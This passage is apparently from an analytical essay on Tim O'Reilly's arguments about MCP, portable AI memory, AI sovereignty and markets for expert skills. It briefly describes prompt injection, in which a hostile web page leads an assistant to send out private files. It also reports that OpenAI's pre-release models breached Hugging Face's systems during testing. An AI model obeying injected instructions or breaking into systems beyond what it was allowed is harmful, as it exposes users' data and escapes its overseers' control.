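The top ten servers had 45.7% of all the stars. The top tenth had 88.3%, and the other 2,600 or so shared the rest. Three categories received 72.6% of the stars: computer and web automation, software engineering, and database and search. In most categories the most popular servers could both read and write, so an agent could use them to look things up, change a file or send a message.

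The authors warned that a few servers, and the companies whose APIs they use, could gain too much control. But only three of the top ten servers depended on a single cloud service. Most of the others could run on the user's own computer, where no company could cut them off. Independent developers had written the popular servers for the design program Figma and the 3D program Blender without official endorsement. O'Reilly hopes for this sort of contribution.

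Stars are a poor measure of use, since a developer can star a project without ever running it, and heavy users may not bother to star it. The entry with the most stars, Browser Use, had 61,000, but it is a general tool for automating web browsers, and many people use it without MCP. The study also left out repositories that contained several servers.

More importantly, the paper covers servers but not clients. O'Reilly's claim about AI markets depends on whether people can change models and applications more easily, which a count of servers can't show. For example, ten popular servers that work with every model might help competition more than thousands that work with only one.

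For *Building MCP servers in the real world*, Orosz and Nilsson (2025) collected accounts from 46 software engineers that December and interviewed Jeremiah Lowin, who created a popular toolkit for building servers. Lowin thought perhaps ten public servers were heavily used and many others had almost no users. This agrees with the star counts, but he added that most use happens inside companies, where outsiders can't see it. His typical user wants to query their employer's data. A company that builds a private server for this still benefits from the protocol, but outsiders can't copy or improve the server.

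In July 2026, API Evangelist's *The Model Context Protocol Standard*, a report generated with AI from open data, found MCP material for 3,060 providers. Only 672 of them published a server that anyone could reach. For 1,879 of the others, no server existed, and API Evangelist had worked out the list of tools itself. Counts of MCP servers can therefore overstate how many services an agent can use.

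### MCP at the end of 2026

The MCP project reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits in July 2026, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) described a fourfold increase during the year. Automated systems may download the same kit many times, so these figures don't measure the number of users. A better sign of use comes from the software-monitoring company Honeycomb, which told the project that agents now make nearly 20% of the interactive queries on its service.

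In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a branch of the Linux Foundation that it had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. A2A and the skills standard have since moved there too. By October 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) had 305 members, including Ant Group, Royal Bank of Canada and the US standards agency NIST.

O'Reilly calls the move "at least a partial guarantee" of MCP's independence, and "partial" seems right. Soria Parra, the Anthropic engineer who co-invented MCP, is one of the two lead maintainers of the skills standard, so the company keeps some influence over what it gave away. But people can contribute to that standard without joining the foundation. O'Reilly has warned against dominant committees as well as dominant companies, and a foundation that houses all the main agent protocols could become a dominant committee.

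Security remains the protocol's weak point. Dash thought in 2025 that the risks were "enormously high" and that the protocol did little about them. In December of that year, most clients still couldn't display a request for confirmation in the middle of a task, so, as Lowin explained to Orosz and Nilsson, a company like PayPal couldn't rely on getting confirmation before moving a customer's money. The July 2026 version makes such requests easier for servers to support. It also requires applications to check which login server sent a response, and stops them from reusing one login server's credentials with another.

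These changes help establish who is making a request, but a hostile web page can still include instructions that a model mistakes for its user's. An assistant that can only read might then give a wrong answer, but one that can also write might send out private files.

Some developers think MCP is unnecessary. API Evangelist considers it worth building on top of a real, versioned API but "pure overhead" when it merely repackages an API. The typical server in its data offers 11 tools, but the largest offers 588, and a model would have to read a long list of descriptions to choose among them. O'Reilly and his co-authors concede in *Protocols and Power* that ordinary code may be more efficient for a task that a business repeats many times.

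This objection gets stronger as AI gets better at programming. If an agent can read a service's documentation and write its own link in a few minutes, 500 custom links are no longer much of an obstacle. O'Reilly could accept that, because he has never insisted that MCP must survive. He notes that agents can use the internet's older protocols, and that they already rely heavily on Unix tools designed more than 50 years ago. But an agent that writes its own link still needs the service's API, and the company that owns the API decides what the API will provide.

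## What protocols leave closed, and what he would add

Google came to dominate browsers and email, although both run on open protocols. In *Protocols and Power*, O'Reilly and his co-authors attribute this to Google's better products and the links between them. The email protocol lets a Gmail user write to people on any other service, but it covers only the exchange of messages. Google keeps the user's years of mail, contacts and appointments, and a new competitor starts with none of them.

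AI protocols have similar limits. They don't transfer a user's accumulated data to a competitor, supply data centres, ensure that people are paid for the knowledge an agent uses, or prevent criminals from misusing an open model.

### How context locks users in

The authors compare an AI model without context to a borrowed phone, which works but lacks your contacts, messages and logins. They describe a "context flywheel" in which each conversation or uploaded file improves an assistant's answers, better answers attract more users, and those users supply more data.

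The flywheel combines two effects, one from a user's own data and one from everyone else's. Suppose a woman has used one assistant for a year, and it has built up a record of her allergies, her job and the tone she likes in letters. If she moves to a competitor, she has to explain all this again, so she may stay even if the competitor is slightly better. Portable data would solve that problem. But she still couldn't take what the company has learned from millions of other people's conversations, so the largest company might still have the best product even if everyone could leave easily.

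MCP doesn't solve either problem, because it can fetch only what a service offers through its API. The authors report that Salesforce, which owns the workplace chat service Slack, was limiting access for Glean, a company that helps AI systems use a firm's scattered documents and messages. Atlassian and Notion were doing the same, and all three were launching products that competed with Glean's. Slack also changed its API rules, supposedly to limit how language models used its data, and the authors expected the change to harm developers in general.

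In their other example, Anthropic temporarily cut off the coding application Windsurf's direct access to Claude when OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. The dispute was over access to a model rather than data, but it shows that a company can publish an open protocol and still shut out a competitor.

An API can also stay open but leave out the most useful information. Meta personalises its chatbot with a user's Facebook and Instagram history, but it doesn't give other developers the full profile. In 2025 OpenAI didn't let developers retrieve a user's ChatGPT memories, even with the user's consent.

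### The open-banking model

O'Reilly and his co-authors would require major platforms to give accredited developers data that came from a user, at no charge, if the user consents. The rule would apply first to the main AI developers and the companies that the EU designates as gatekeepers. Users could also move an assistant's memory between applications, and correct or delete it.

They would also limit what companies do with the data. An assistant could remember that someone is vegetarian when it recommends a restaurant, but a company could not use therapy-like conversations to target advertising. Sensitive questions would go to a private mode unless the user chose otherwise.

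Their model is open banking. An EU law, the Second Payment Services Directive, requires banks to give licensed financial companies free, real-time access to basic account data and payment functions. A budgeting app can therefore show a customer's accounts at several banks together. To get a licence, a company must show that it meets security and data standards. In the United States, a technical standard called FDX builds security into how banks and developers share data. The authors admit that end-to-end encryption and permissions for individual topics are outside MCP's scope.

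Bank records are much simpler than user context. As the authors acknowledge, regulators would have to define "core user context" for conversations, computer code, preferences and habits. If a user asks about cots and school places, the company's software may infer that they have a child, and it is unclear whether the user or the company owns that inference. Workplace data is another problem, because an employee who exports a Slack conversation also exports what their colleagues wrote.

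Portability creates its own privacy risks. Each developer allowed to read someone's memories could leak them, and the more information an assistant holds about its user, the more a hostile web page could get it to reveal. The authors accept that AI lacks the security standards and accreditation needed for sharing memories.

Free access also means the platform pays to handle the requests. The authors mention in a picture caption that JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, is unhappy with open banking, and they link to a CNBC report about data requests straining the bank's systems. They don't answer the complaint, which would be more serious for AI, since an agent can make thousands of requests in the time a person makes one. A charge that covered the cost of each request would be a reasonable compromise, provided the platform could not raise it to keep competitors out.

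### Portable memory at the end of 2026

An AI assistant's memory has become easier to move, though users mostly do it by hand. *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026) describes a tool that Google launched in March 2026. The user copies a prompt from Gemini into another assistant, which summarizes what it remembers. The user then pastes the summary into Gemini. Google doesn't need the other company's cooperation, so the lock-in is weaker than it looked in 2025.

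But the old assistant chooses what to include in the summary, and the user may not notice what is missing. Gaertner points out that such a log records the system's interpretation of what people meant more than their actual words. The summary also goes out of date, so anyone who wanted to use two assistants side by side would have to keep copying new ones.

Several groups have proposed something more permanent. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026) outlines a "Human Context Protocol" for personal memory, and W3C's *Call for Participation in AI Agent Memory Interoperability Community Group* (2026) announced a group to write an open specification. W3C, the web's main standards body, hosts the group but has not endorsed its work. In *Memory Belongs to the User*, Kryvoblotskyi, Stulova and Hamolia (2026) proposed another standard and complained that users can't prove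 a company has deleted their memories. According to Downes (2026), in *Memory should be sovereign, and measurable*, Mozilla suggested a standard information sheet on 3 December that would let people compare memory systems as they compare cars.

O'Reilly's group has written prototype software that reads the histories of more than twelve coding agents, according to its funding application, Manifund's *interoperable agent memory*. Each agent saves its history in a different format, so the program converts every conversation turn into a common format that records who contributed it, its content, the tools the agent used and the project it concerned. Other applications can then search the combined history through MCP.

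The prototype works with files that coding agents leave on the user's computer, so it can't reach memories that OpenAI keeps on its own servers. It also can't write to a shared memory yet. The group still has to decide who may read or change what, and with whose consent. It asked for $30,000, most of it for three months of part-time engineering, and said it hoped to turn the design into an internet standard. It named resistance from AI companies as the main non-technical risk.

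A letter on the website Interoperable Context (2026), last updated on 7 December, suggests this worry was justified. In the letter, OpenAI, Microsoft, Notion and Nvidia promise to support common formats for skills, instructions and documents, but they write that users and platforms may "reasonably expect" conversation histories and memories to stay private within one platform. This leaves out much of the context O'Reilly's group wanted to free. Privacy is a good reason not to share someone's memories without asking, but it doesn't justify refusing a user who wants to move them. Anthropic and Google are not among the letter's four collaborators.

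John Battelle, who ran the Web 2.0 Summit with O'Reilly, would not let companies decide whether to share data. In *Missing Mechanisms*, Battelle (2026) praises the memory project and recalls his 2018 proposal for a law requiring every company above a certain size to provide data in a form that other software can read. *Protocols and Power* also calls for compulsory access. A voluntary standard will probably cover only the data companies don't mind sharing.

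### Who owns the servers

A person with portable memories and a free model still needs a computer powerful enough to run it. In his June 2026 essay on AI sovereignty for O'Reilly Media, O'Reilly wrote that "open weights running on three companies' servers is not sovereignty." Models can be copied anywhere, but data centres need land, chips, electricity and cooling water, and large ones cost tens of billions of dollars. If only the models are open, he argues, the owners of the infrastructure will gradually take back whatever that openness achieved.

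In the same essay, O'Reilly asks whether every open system ends up captured. He thinks the pattern is a natural part of the technology cycle, but he advises against trying to rebuild what was lost, as Mastodon and Bluesky did by remaking Twitter with better rules. Neither has grown as large as hoped, and he expects the same result for countries that build their own versions of the leading AI models.

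He would rather they worked at a level that a centralised company "structurally can't reach". His examples are open agent protocols, AI that answers to local democratic and legal institutions, and specialist systems for problems that the world market neglects. This is a plan for staying ahead of capture, and it gives no reason to think any particular open system will last. Agent protocols are a strange example, since Anthropic wrote MCP and Google wrote A2A.

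O'Reilly's model for countries is federation, in which each has some capacity of its own and can still work with the others. He compares this to Brazil's effort to make more of its own vaccines and drug ingredients. Brazil needs laboratories, trained staff and regulators so that a foreign supplier can't cut it off, but it doesn't need to invent medicines to compete with Pfizer. For AI, he imagines an "intelligence grid" that would send some tasks to the best models in large data centres and others to local models under the user's control, depending on cost, privacy and the knowledge required.

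He thinks governments should pay for much of this. Drawing on the economist Mariana Mazzucato, he argues that public spending has often created the foundations for new industries. He cites the EU's planned AI "gigafactories" and India's national AI programme as attempts to do this again.

Public investment would reduce dependence on the large cloud companies, but a country that buys foreign chips would still depend on their makers. O'Reilly acknowledges that a handful of countries control the chip supply. A government that owns the servers could also become a gatekeeper. He wants AI to be accountable to democratic institutions, yet he counts the Gulf states' data centres as serious efforts at sovereignty. Citizens there would have little say over how their rulers used the data centres.

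### The missing mechanisms

O'Reilly looks mainly to new markets to pay the people whose knowledge AI uses. In "Missing Mechanisms for the Agentic Economy", published in Asimov's Addendum in spring 2026, he turns to mechanism design, in which economists start with the result they want and work backwards to rules under which self-interested people will produce it. Leonid Hurwicz founded the field in the 1960s while studying how a planner could make good decisions when the necessary information was scattered among people with reasons to hide it.

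A standard example is a sealed auction in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. Suppose an advertisement is worth $5 to a company and its only rival bids $3. The company would win and pay $3 whether it bid $5 or $4, but if it bid $2 it would lose an advertisement worth buying at $3. It therefore does best by bidding what the advertisement is worth to it.

O'Reilly uses the term much more loosely. He counts the web, Google's search rankings and even the internet's method of splitting data into packets as mechanisms, because they let people help others while pursuing their own interests. These are useful examples of good design, but calling them mechanisms doesn't supply the economists' proofs that people will behave as the designer intends.

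His favourite precedent is YouTube's Content ID, which compares uploaded videos with a library of recordings. The owner of a matching song can leave the video up and take a share of the advertising income, so the owner, the video's maker and YouTube can all earn something.

An AI answer is harder to trace to its sources, because it may draw on thousands of texts without copying a recognisable passage from any of them. O'Reilly also wants a system in which no single gatekeeper takes most of the benefit. Content ID, his best example, solves the payment problem but not the control problem, because Google owns it and sets the rules.

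His list of missing mechanisms begins with a market where experts could sell skills. Buyers would need a way to judge quality, such as someone to certify that a medical skill follows current guidelines. Someone would also have to update the skill when the guidelines change. Agents would need registries to find services, and something like Google's early search results to identify the best one. Developers have proposed charging for each MCP call, but O'Reilly reported that none of these schemes had caught on.

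He also wants neutral routing, meaning that an assistant should choose services for the user's benefit. If ChatGPT shows a traveller Booking.com and not Airbnb, the traveller can't tell why. OpenAI has said that commercial considerations play no part, but O'Reilly is skeptical. A neutrality rule would therefore need a way to check the company's choices, which is the disclosure problem he started with in 2024.

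Twenty people, including economists, internet engineers and MCP developers, discussed these problems at the Rockefeller Foundation's centre in Bellagio, Italy, from 27 April to 1 May 2026, according to the AI Disclosures Project's *Missing Mechanisms for the Future Human+AI Economy* (2026). Microsoft's Paul Farrow led a session on the company's marketplace for publishers' content, and O'Reilly's colleague Sruly Rosenblat presented "Skills Cards" for judging quality. None of the 19 named participants worked for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, whose cooperation most of the proposals would need.

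The participants prepared prototypes and draft technical proposals, but the meeting's page listed only a report to donors, with the rest to follow. By October, the AI Disclosures Project's *Missing Mechanisms for the Human+AI Economy* (2026) listed the memory initiative as launched and the skills marketplace as work in progress. It also listed a prototype that lets agents find and message one another without a central registry, and a concept note for a registry that would rank information by how much it helps an agent. The project doesn't credit any of these to the Bellagio meeting, and the memory work builds on ideas O'Reilly's group published the year before.

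### Whether human expertise will keep its price

O'Reilly has a direct interest in the market for skills because his company is working out how to turn its authors' knowledge into skills and sell them. The company has also worried for some time about how AI will affect that knowledge. IT Revolution's *Grappling with the Bitter Lesson* (2025), the abstract of a talk from the company, describes AI as a challenge to businesses that rely on unique expertise.

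In "Human-Pilled", O'Reilly accepts Sutton's "bitter lesson" about computing power, but argues that people can still give a model focus. His evidence is a story about Andrew Odewahn, O'Reilly Media's chief technology officer. An engineering manager said his team was overloaded and asked to hire someone. Odewahn had his AI research assistant examine the department's work, and its analysis supported the request. He then asked it what O'Reilly Media's experts would say, using an MCP server that draws on the company's books. The new answer relied on Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering*, where "toil" means repetitive work that grows along with a computer system. It recommended finding the cause of the extra work instead of hiring.

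The second answer is more interesting, but O'Reilly doesn't report whether it was right. He writes that the model probably knew much of this material already, because AI companies had "more or less pirated our books". If so, Odewahn might have got the same advice by naming the book in his question, without paying for the server. O'Reilly also notes that a "magic word" such as "GTD" (the productivity method Getting Things Done) can call up a body of knowledge, which is useful to anyone who knows the word but hard to charge for.

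Experts have a better chance of selling what a model could not have learned in training, such as recent findings, a company's private methods or this month's clinical guidelines. Customers may also pay for someone to take responsibility for the advice. And a good skill can save money because an agent doesn't have to work out the same procedure every time. O'Reilly ran into this problem when Anthropic's Fable repeatedly had to rediscover how his Mac was set up.

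His group's planned marketplace would pay authors for skills that "measurably improve agents". This is a sensible test of value, but it means that skills would lose value as models improve, in line with the bitter lesson. Suppose a skill raises an agent's success rate from 60% to 80%. If the next model succeeds 78% of the time without help, the skill adds at most a few points and its author would have to charge much less. Authors would need to keep producing new knowledge.

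The marketplace also conflicts with O'Reilly's original reason for liking skills, that anyone could read one, change it and share the result. Buyers could give such skills away, so the group plans to sell "rights-protected" ones. Restrictions might help authors earn a living, but they would make skills less like the web pages that beginners once learned from by using View Source.

In a sympathetic reply to "Human-Pilled", Battelle agrees that the industry spends far too little on mechanisms that would turn AI's abilities into opportunities for other people, though he calls these mechanisms "architectures of control". He doesn't discuss what expertise will be worth once models improve.

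### Attackers can participate too

Anyone can use an open system, including criminals. Someone planning a cyberattack could combine automated tools with a cheap open model, and no company could refuse the request. In "Human-Pilled", O'Reilly mentions OpenAI's statement that its pre-release models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during testing in summer 2026. He uses the incident to illustrate agents running out of control, but criminals could also use an open model with similar abilities.

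O'Reilly doesn't answer this objection in his essays on protocols, missing mechanisms or AI sovereignty. He comes closest in "Missing Mechanisms", where he writes that authorities can inspect protocols for abuse, as banks look for fraud on payment networks and email companies filter spam. Such inspection could help when an agent uses a shared service. It would do much less against someone who runs an open model on their own computer and sends ordinary internet traffic, because nobody else sees the instructions they give the model.

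In the same essay he compares regulators who look only at models to inspectors who check cars at the factory and ignore how people drive them. But developers of an open model lose control of it once they publish the weights. They can't take the weights back from a criminal, whereas a closed provider can cancel the criminal's account. The criminal might then open another account, so keeping weights closed could make attacks harder without stopping them.

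The objection applies to open weights far more than to MCP or portable memory, which also work with closed models. O'Reilly could accept limits on releasing the most dangerous models and keep most of his programme. But the smaller countries and companies in his sovereignty essay would have to keep renting those models from the labs.
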